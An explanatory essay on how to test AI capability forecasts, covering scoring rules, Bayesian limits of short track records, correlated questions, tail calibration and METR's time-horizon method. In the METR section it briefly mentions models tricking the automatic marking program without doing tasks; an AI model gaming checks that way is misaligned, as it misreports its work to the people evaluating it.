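# Testing AI capability forecasts in the short term when the outcomes that matter are rare and distant

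## What AI forecasts predict and how they are scored

AI forecasts are predictions, usually with probabilities and dates, of what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and what will follow from it. Researchers, forecasting platforms, think tanks and AI companies publish them, and governments and investors use them in planning. The best-known forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Others concern the automation of AI research or catastrophes caused by AI.

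Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, because AGI has not arrived. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat this as the field's basic weakness in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND. Forecasters have records on nearer, smaller developments, such as next year's test scores. How useful a good record on these is for judging forecasts of large, distant events depends on exactly what each forecast was about.

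### Three kinds of target

Benchmark scores are the easiest target to check. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A typical question is whether any AI system will score above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, by the end of a given year. When the date comes, someone settles the question by looking up the best score. Many such questions reach their deadline every year.

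A capability threshold is a point at which AI can do some large piece of real work, such as all the coding at an AI company, or all of AI research. Each threshold is crossed only once, and people can disagree about whether it has been crossed. For example, Google DeepMind's safety framework has a threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but doesn't specify how much acceleration is substantial. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a version that outsiders could check, in which a model must make AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The proposal measures progress by benchmark scores, for lack of another measure that would give an objective number, so whether the threshold has been crossed depends on benchmark results.

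Even a numerical threshold can be hard to judge. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy that has two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. In November 2026 Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thought it already had. She relied on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR employs Cotra, but she had no part in the assessment. Its central estimate was a doubling of pace on well-defined tasks. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1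 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A forecast that gave a 70% chance to "Anthropic crosses the threshold in 2026" would therefore be hard to score.

Rare outcomes are events with a low probability in any one year and few or no precedents. Examples include a catastrophe caused by AI and a runaway speed-up of AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems and years of progress take only months. Questions about such events resolve "no" year after year, and those results barely distinguish a forecaster who gave a probability of 1% from one who gave 0.1%. If a question did resolve "yes", scoring the forecasts would matter little by then.

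Forecasts also differ in lead time, which is how far in the future the predicted outcome lies. A short-term test compares a forecast with something measurable within about three years. This is usually a benchmark score or similar indicator, occasionally a threshold, and almost never a rare outcome.

### The measures

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, against roughly 90% for human experts. After that, the leading models' scores clustered in the high 80s. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, so a five-year forecast cannot rely on any single existing benchmark.

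Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines 41 benchmarks into a capability index called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). When several models have taken the same tests, their results show which tests are harder, and a model earns a higher ECI value by doing well on the harder ones. These overlaps link old models to new ones even when the two share no useful test. ECI values are abstract, so Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI value into the score a model at that level should get.

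METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) instead expresses ability in human working time. The task time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI completes with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates it from a curve fitted to success rates on tasks of many lengths. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, which the AI often completes several times faster. This measure can also saturate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded task suite as already "nearly saturated", and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable. The full title of the newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also mentions the growing difficulty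 of measurement.

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. An uplift of 2 in coding means that programmers finish in half the time. Asking programmers is a poor way to measure it. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR in which experienced open-source developers using early-2025 tools believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since, but the gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured is a reason to be careful with staff surveys. Uplift in coding is also different from faster AI progress. If coding isn't what limits the research, doubling programmers' output won't make the models improve any sooner.

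### From a score to an outcome

People care about measured scores because they hope to infer real-world capabilities from them, and from those capabilities, outcomes such as mass automation or a disaster. A forecast can be right about one of these three and wrong about the next.

There is some slack already in the score. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a benchmark result as an observation that a model, a test and a procedure produce together. Shortened a little, his formula is

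Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where Y is the score, θ the underlying ability, p the prompting or agent set-up, r the computing budget while the model works, j the judge or marking procedure, and ε the error. The function h belongs to a particular version of a particular benchmark. So Y can rise because θ rose, or because someone gave the model more attempts, better tools or a more lenient judge. Costa adds what a dated forecast needs beyond this: a definite target, something to measure progress along (calendar time, say, or the computing power that goes into training), and a rule for when the threshold counts as crossed. If the benchmark changes version on the way, the forecaster also needs a way to convert old scores into new ones.

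The step from score to capability is longer. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs:

- The human times come from people with little background on the task, closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who knows the project.
- The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons vary greatly between fields.
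- The tasks are clean, with success criteria that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can mark.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account of the November 2026 update, some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Someone could therefore have forecast the time horizon perfectly and still been wrong to conclude that AI would by then be designing useful evaluations.

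Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector trailed adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads much faster, so the same delay can't be assumed for AI. Some outcomes don't require wide deployment. A runaway speed-up of research could happen inside one company before the public had used any of the systems involved, and an AI well short of general intelligence might still be dangerous in biology or computer security.

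Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that an AI system will reach a certain benchmark score, a 50% chance that it has a real capability if it reaches that score, and a 10% chance of disaster if it has the capability. Suppose also, for simplicity, that disaster cannot happen any other way. Her probability of disaster is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4.5%. A colleague gives the same first two figures but puts the last at 0.1%, so his probability of disaster is 0.045%. If the system reaches the score, her probability rises to 5% and his to 0.05%. Both predicted the score equally well, but their probabilities of disaster still differ by a factor of a hundred.

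### Where the numbers come from

Forecasters use several methods. Expert surveys ask AI researchers for probabilities or dates. Tournaments put the same questions to many people and score the answers. Some entrants are superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. Structural models are meant to represent causes, such as how computing power, better algorithms and AI's own contribution to research combine to produce progress. A scenario describes one possible future as a dated story, which readers can later compare with events. The methods overlap a good deal. For example, a scenario may rest on a structural model that takes its starting values from a trend.

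### Resolution, calibration and scores

A forecasting question is resolved by checking what happened against rules its author set beforehand. Rules that anyone can apply tend to narrow what is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues suspect this is partly why crowd forecasts of AGI give earlier dates than expert surveys do, since a narrow definition of AGI is easier to meet.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and measuring it requires enough resolved questions. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Calibration alone is a weak test. If one in ten events in a set of questions happens, someone who answers "10%" to every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely.

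Scoring rules grade the individual forecasts. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: (p − y)². Lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for complete certainty in the right answer and negative otherwise, so values nearer zero are better. (Some authors flip the sign.) Take two forecasters who give 2% and 20% to the same event:

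| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | −3.91 | −0.02 |
| 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 | −1.61 | −0.22 |

Under both rules, the 20% forecaster scores clearly better if the event happens, and the 2% forecaster scores slightly better if it does not. The rules differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. A Brier score can never be worse than 1, but the log score has no lower limit, and anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then occurs gets minus infinity.

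Both rules are proper, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines to mean that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. The absolute difference between p and y is not proper. Under that score, a forecaster who believed a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening would do best to state zero.

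Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. If the two forecasters in the table repeated their forecasts over a long series of events, 10% of which happened, the 2% forecaster would average a Brier score of 0.096 and the 20% forecaster 0.100, so the 2% forecaster would rank first. Their average log scores would be −0.41 and −0.36, which would put the 20% forecaster first. Large forecasting platforms use both rules, with Good Judgment Open using the Brier score and Metaculus the log score.

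Many AI forecasting questions are about a quantity, such as the best score on some benchmark next December, and the forecaster answers with a probability distribution. These forecasts are often scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in effect adds up the Brier scores at every possible threshold. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) scored one set of language model forecasts with both the CRPS and a Brier score at a single threshold. The more capable models scored better than the less capable ones on the Brier score but worse on the CRPS, because the CRPS counted errors in the upper tail that the single threshold missed.

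## How much a short record can say about a rare event

Suppose a forecaster has accurately predicted three years of benchmark scores and also has a view on how likely a catastrophe or a runaway speed-up of AI research is. Bayes' rule determines how much her record should raise anyone's confidence in that view. Under this rule, the odds between two hypotheses after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation was under one hypothesis than under the other. If both hypotheses made the observation equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

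### Evidence that both hypotheses predict

A few years of data can barely distinguish the hypothesis that AI progresses steadily from the hypothesis that it progresses steadily but has a 5% chance each year of a sudden jump. In any year without a jump, both predict the same benchmark scores, so accurate score predictions don't favor either one. The only evidence against the jump hypothesis is the absence of a jump, which had a 95% probability each year under that hypothesis. Three years without a jump had a probability of 0.95³, or about 0.857, under the jump hypothesis and 1 under steady progress. Someone who started at even odds should now give the jump hypothesis a probability of 0.857/1.857, or about 46%. Her probability of a jump in the next three years falls from 7.1% to 6.6%. Her belief in the jump hypothesis would fall below 5% only after 58 years without a jump.

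The result depends heavily on how large a yearly chance the hypothesis claims:

| Claimed yearly chance of a jump | Belief after 3 quiet years | Belief after 10 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 47% |
| 5% | 46% | 37% |
| 20% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |

All four start from 50%. A few years without a jump should make someone who expects one any day now less confident, but should barely change the view of someone who thinks a jump is unlikely in any given year.

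Many people who expect a jump think it will come only after AI can do most of AI research by itself, so they don't treat its chance as constant. Until then, the two hypotheses make the same predictions, including that there will be no jump, so a decade without one would not change the odds between them. Likewise, current data can't change the odds between growth curves that match now and separate later.

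Some disputes about AI come close to this pattern. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere observes that some views of how AI will go are unfalsifiable until AI turns on humanity. People who hold these views often don't have opinions about the next few years that are strong enough to bet on. He thinks this is why a series of conversations in late 2021 involving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, didn't end in $100,000 bets.

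### How many questions it takes

Even when two forecasters do disagree about observable events, low probabilities take a long time to check. Suppose one of them gives 1% to each of many independent events whose true probability is 3%. Each question adds, on average,

0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of 3%. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, about 3.0, so it takes about 230 questions on average. Roughly seven of the events would happen, where the 1% forecaster expected two or three. Telling a true 70% from a claimed 50% takes only about 36 questions. Telling a true 0.3% from a claimed 0.1% takes about 2,300.

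The expected Brier scores of the two forecasts differ by only (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004, per question. After 230 questions, the forecaster who wrongly said 1% would still have the better score about 18% of the time.

The record on AI catastrophe comes from only one world and grows one year at a time. Ten years without a catastrophe are still consistent with a yearly probability of up to about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. Three years are consistent with up to 63%. Lowering the limit below 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe if the risk stayed constant, which is unlikely for AI. Researchers can get more observations only by replaying simulated worlds many times, as Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) do in *ForecastBench-Sim*.

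Mixing rare events with ordinary ones makes skill at forecasting the rare ones even harder to detect. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% probability. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips gets an average Brier score of 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves her score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15. Her average is about 0.10, and she ranks first because lower scores are better. Choosing forecasters by their average Brier score on such a mix therefore mostly selects people who are good at questions near 50%.

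In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first forecaster always reports the true probability. The second does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, which overestimates the rarest events, sometimes by a huge factor. For a 95% chance that the first outscores the second, they would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score.

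The floor, ε, is 0.01 here. Only a fraction ε of events lies below it. On those events the honest forecaster gains about ε per question in log score, or ε² in Brier score, so his average lead over all questions is of order ε² or ε³. The variance of the scores across questions is about 0.1. The number of forecasts needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so it scales as 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

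Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". Their two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each gets outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough to detect the difference. A large overestimate can be detected with far fewer questions if one looks only at the rare events. If a forecaster gave 1% to events with a true probability of one in a million, and about 300 of them failed to happen, that record would be about 20 times as likely under the true probability as under her forecast. For AI catastrophes, though, nobody can assemble even ten independent cases, and no scoring rule can make up for the lack of cases.

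### Correlated questions

All these counts assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI mostly aren't. Next December's best scores in mathematics, coding and science will all depend on how much computing power the leading companies bought and whether some new training method worked. A rule of thumb from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If n outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as

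n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred questions are worth about nine. Asking a thousand brings this only to ten. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred questions are worth about three. A forecaster who got fifty AI questions right in 2026 because she expected a fast year has, to a first approximation, been right once.

Paleka and colleagues describe how forecasting competitions can reward recklessness. In September 2024, a careful forecaster predicting many political and economic events of 2025 would estimate their probabilities under each possible winner of the presidential election and average them. A reckless one would treat one candidate's victory as certain, which gives about an even chance of a terrible score and about an even chance of beating every careful forecaster. When many people or language models compete, the winner has probably made a bet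 of this kind. The winner of a 2022 contest said he had arranged his answers to maximise his chance of winning. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, likewise shows that winning a tournament is weaker evidence of being among the very best forecasters than most people would think.

As a remedy, Paleka and colleagues propose testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new starting date, so that no single hidden factor affects all of them. AI forecasting has had few such periods. If each period lasts three years, there have been only about two since GPT-3 came out in 2020, and capabilities rose fast in both.

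### Which questions resolve first

Questions that resolve within three years are not a random sample of the questions that matter, partly because of how organisers choose them. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) describes the selection process in the tournaments that produced the first superforecasters, which a US intelligence research agency sponsored. The organisers wanted questions that were neither hopeless nor trivial, so they used events that experts had judged in advance to have a probability between 10% and 90%, which deliberately excluded rare events. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the superforecasting team's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower (better) than those of its competitors. Tetlock and his colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events get rarer, for sound statistical reasons.

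Deadlines distort scores in a less obvious way. A question such as "Will AI do X by 2036?" can resolve early only as a "yes". Suppose 100 such questions each have a true probability of 50%, and the events arrive at a steady rate over ten years. One forecaster always says 50% and another always says 90%. After two years, about 13 of the events have happened, and nobody can score the other questions yet. On those 13, the overconfident forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.25. After ten years, when all 100 questions can be scored, the overconfident forecaster's average is about 0.41 and the accurate one's is still 0.25. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early like this, and at least 10% in another.

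Questions with short deadlines, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe this year, bias the record in the opposite direction, because each year without a catastrophe slightly favours whoever gave the lowest probability. A record that contains both kinds of question can make people who expect milestones soon look good, along with people who expect no disasters, even if neither group has shown much skill.

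The mix of topics matters too. Paleka and colleagues examined a version of ForecastBench, an ongoing test of language model forecasters. Of its 6,402 questions, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts, and only 259 concerned science and technology. A model's overall score on such a set mostly measures how well it predicts counts of violent incidents.

### Whether skill carries over

Forecasting is partly a general skill, so a good record is some reason to trust a forecaster. Superforecasters combine many kinds of information and guard against common biases, and these habits have worked on geopolitical questions. But habits that win short tournaments may do harm in long ones. Sempere gives the example of the rule that things will change more slowly than you think, which is usually right over a few months but may be wrong over decades. A forecaster who keeps score over short periods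 will learn to rely on this rule, perhaps without knowing where the intuition came from.

The error from such a habit grows with lead time. If a quantity doubles every year and a cautious forecaster expects it to grow by 50% a year, her forecast will be 25% too low after one year and too low by a factor of about 18 after ten.

Sempere describes a purer version in which a forecaster always predicts no change. Suppose a worldwide pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year. One forecaster correctly says 2% each year and another says 0.1%. There is an 82% chance that ten years pass without a pandemic, and in that case the second forecaster, though wrong about the risk, has a total log score about 0.2 higher than the first. In a year when a pandemic does start, the second forecaster scores 3.0 lower.

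Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers often have no record as forecasters, while superforecasters lack the technical knowledge. There is no empirical basis for deciding whose view of AGI should count for more. Good forecasters also disagree with each other. Sempere notes that his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, leaned towards expecting transformative change from AI, while the forecasters picked by the Forecasting Research Institute for its study of existential risk leaned against it. In tournament data, people's short-run accuracy showed no clear correlation with their beliefs about the risk.

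Forecasting skill may still carry over to rare events. Tetlock and his colleagues note that, when they wrote, nobody had tested whether superforecasting teams could adapt to rare, extreme risks, and that neither they nor their critics knew how improbable an event had to be before the teams' advantage disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill transfers only between similar events. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe her. But they accept that a good record on AI milestones is evidence about future milestones. For now, it seems reasonable to treat a record of predicting benchmark scores as support for a forecast of next year's scores, weaker support for a forecast of when AI will automate coding, and hardly any support for a claim about what superhuman systems would do.

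### Calibration in the tails

A forecaster can be well calibrated overall and badly wrong about extreme events. Suppose she answers "5%" to 200 questions, 180 about ordinary upsets and 20 about events without precedent, and ten of the 200 events happen. Her calibration at 5% is then perfect, whichever ten they were. If all ten were ordinary upsets, the unprecedented events may have had a true probability of 0.1%, in which case she overestimated it fiftyfold. If three of the ten were unprecedented, she may have underestimated the probability of such events threefold.

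Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, found something similar in real data. They compared 624 volunteers who forecast world events with the crowd's average forecast. The average beat 519 of them under the Brier score, but only 333, just over half, under another proper scoring rule that heavily penalises giving a low probability to an event that then happens. The crowd was good at predicting that things would stay as they were, but its forecasts were bad when things changed. Merkle and Steyvers don't recommend the second rule for general use, partly because it scarcely distinguishes between forecasts above about 70%. Still, their result suggests caution about crowd forecasts of AI, where the outcomes people worry about are all breaks with the status quo.

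Statisticians have a name for the missing property. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define it for forecasts of a quantity Y, such as tomorrow's rainfall. Let F be the forecast distribution, so that 1 − F(t) is the stated probability that Y will exceed some high level t. Tail calibration has two parts, and both must hold as t gets more and more extreme:

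- Occurrence: Y exceeds t about as often as the forecasts said it would, so the ratio of the actual probability to the average stated probability approaches 1.
- Severity: when Y does exceed t, the forecast is also right about by how much. The forecast distribution of the excess is F_t(x) = (F(t + x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)), and the values F_t(Y − t) should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Forecasts can pass the first check and fail the second. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster whose guess about how extreme each occasion will be is unrelated to the occasion. His probabilities of exceeding any given level are right on average. But most extremes come when he isn't expecting them, so he underestimates their size.

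A forecast can be calibrated overall without being calibrated in the tail, and *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that the reverse is also possible. Allen and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, since a forecaster can change the far end of a distribution while only negligibly worsening the expected score. They prove that using several rules together doesn't help. Their own diagnostic tools work on European rainfall because the records are long and include many extreme days. With AI, someone could check whether 80% intervals for next year's benchmark scores contain the result 80% of the time, but this wouldn't test the top thousandth of each forecast distribution.

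### Probability and size

Most forecasting questions ask whether something will happen, but for disasters, how bad it will be often matters more. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, argue that the two are easy to confuse, and that yes/no forecasts are largely unaffected by the extreme events and modelling errors that dominate real losses. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives the example of a trader who thinks the market will probably go up but bets on a fall because he thinks a fall could be huge.

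Taleb compares the true expected harm from all disasters larger than some size K with K multiplied by the probability of exceeding it, which is all that a yes/no forecast supplies. For thin-tailed quantities, such as those that follow a normal distribution, the ratio of the first to the second approaches 1 as K grows. For fat-tailed quantities, where the probability of exceeding x falls off like x to the power −α, the ratio approaches α/(α − 1), which is 1.5 when α is 3 and about 7.7 when α is 1.15.

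Suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance to an AI-caused disaster that kills more than a million people. If the first thinks α is 3 and the second thinks it is 1.15, their expected death tolls from such a disaster are 15,000 and about 77,000, yet they would get the same score on the yes/no question whatever happened. Nobody knows whether harm from AI follows a law of this kind. The objection applies to any disaster smaller than human extinction, but not to extinction itself, where the size is fixed and only the probability is in doubt.

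Taleb and others later attacked the superforecasting programme as a masquerade. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock and his colleagues replied that the programme was never meant to assess extreme risks. They also argued that precaution requires probabilities, since Taleb's side accepts that some warnings are frivolous and somebody has to decide which. They asked what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if briefings had raised his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether he would have been more likely to act if he had known the briefers' track records. He probably would have, but those records would have come mostly from questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%.

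### When a short record is strong evidence

The hypotheses discussed so far imply little about the near term. Others make strong near-term predictions, and a short-term test can quickly discredit them if they are wrong. Suppose one person thinks AI progress has stalled and gives a 10% chance to the best score on some hard benchmark rising by ten points within a year. Another extrapolates the trend and gives 80%. If the score rises, the likelihood ratio is 8 in favour of the trend. If an unrelated measure, to which they gave the same probabilities, also rises the following year, the combined ratio is 64, enough to take someone from even odds to over 98% confidence in the trend. Two observations are enough here because the stall hypothesis gave each rise such a low probability.

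The same can apply to theories about rare outcomes. As the table above shows, three quiet years count heavily against a theory that gives a runaway speed-up of AI research a 50% chance each year. A theory can also be refuted if it requires some visible change first, such as a doubling of the pace of research by a certain date. A failed prediction counts more heavily against a theory the more closely the theory was tied to it. Sempere points out that most observers, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, failed to foresee the rise of large language models. That failure counts against whatever picture of AI development led them to expect something else, but it counts against their view of the danger only to the extent that the view depended on that picture.

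A single event can also be strong evidence if someone gave it a tiny probability. Suppose one forecaster gave a jump a 0.1% chance and another gave it 5%. If the jump happens, the likelihood ratio is 50 in favour of the second forecaster. Somebody who had trusted the first forecaster's model a hundred times as much as the second's should now trust it only twice as much. Quiet years would shift her trust the other way much more slowly, since each one favours the first forecaster by a factor of only about 1.05.

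Narayanan and Kapoor think this asymmetry inflates estimates of AI risk. The log score's penalty is unlimited when an event given zero probability happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has reason to choose the higher end of her range. The effect is real but isn't necessarily a bias. A forecaster who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% gets the best expected score under any proper scoring rule by stating the average, about 0.5%, which is also the correct probability given what she knows.

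One surprising event can carry this much weight only if two conditions hold. First, nobody picked the event out of many forecasts after it happened. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance to each of a thousand independent events should expect one of them to happen, and has a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

The second condition is that the event really happened. Paleka and colleagues report error rates of 1% to 5% when a language model with a search engine resolves forecasting questions. If 1% of resolutions are wrong, a question about an event with a true probability of 0.1% will resolve "yes" about 1.1% of the time, and about ten out of eleven of those resolutions will be mistakes. There would be little doubt about a catastrophe that killed millions, but Cotra and Anthropic already disagree about whether AI research has sped up enough to cross a threshold.

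## What repeated measurements of AI systems can test

Checking a forecast of AI capabilities requires measuring successive models in the same way. The check can only reveal forecast errors larger than the measurement error. Many forecasters rely on METR's task time horizon, and errors can enter it at every step.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. It pays them to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Typically about four people attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a study by two Berkeley statisticians. The task's "human time" is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successes in one hour and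 four hours give two hours. For 29% of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 of the suite, METR has no valid measured time and uses an expert's estimate.

METR then connects the AI model to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and runs it six times on each task. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. METR's staff also look for and re-score runs in which the model tricked the marking program without doing the task.

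Next, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task with human time t, α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. When p is 80%, the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, so log₂ t = (α − 1.39)/β. If α is 4.2, β is 0.6 and t is in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes. The same model has a 24% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

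A model can succeed reliably on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail reliably on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that it always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs of a task therefore add less information than the same number of independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures if runs were independent, but the actual figure is 83%.

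The 80% horizon is also read off the fitted curve rather than measured on its own. METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limitations that the curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

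Finally, METR estimates the trend by plotting the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fitting a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR does not use the release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

### The estimated doubling time

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time at about seven months for models released since 2019. METR noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year* points out that only six data points supported this. By August 2025 the evidence was stronger. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days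 in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a suite with 34% more tasks. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too old to work with the new software. On the new suite, time horizons had doubled about every four months since 2024. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

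Over three years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 35 if it doubled every seven months, about 500 if it doubled every four months, and about 1,000 if it doubled every 3.6 months.

Part of the change from seven months to four comes from the period covered, since the first figure includes the slower years from 2019 to 2023. Another part may come from the new tasks. Costa compared the horizons of seven models on the old and new suites and found that one doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. At that rate, a doubling time of five months on the old suite becomes 4.1 months on the new suite without any change in the models. With only seven models, the figure is very uncertain (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). The new tasks can't explain the whole speed-up, because Greenblatt's figures already showed a speed-up on the old suite.

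### When models outgrow the tasks

Most of the tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less. In February 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. The interval also included 24 hours, the horizon Ajeya Cotra had forecast in January for the end of 2026.

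The interval is so wide because the suite had few long tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. The horizon is the point where the success curve crosses 50%, and METR needs tasks on both sides of that point to locate it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the suite had only 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated human time above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Its estimated horizon therefore depended heavily on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve.

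The human times are also least reliable for these tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's dataset gave the easy version of the contributor's task 18 hours and the hard version 10.

Saturation also makes choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the curve fitting. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on earlier models. A forecast that was within 10% of a recent model's horizon before the correction could have been off by more than 10% after it.

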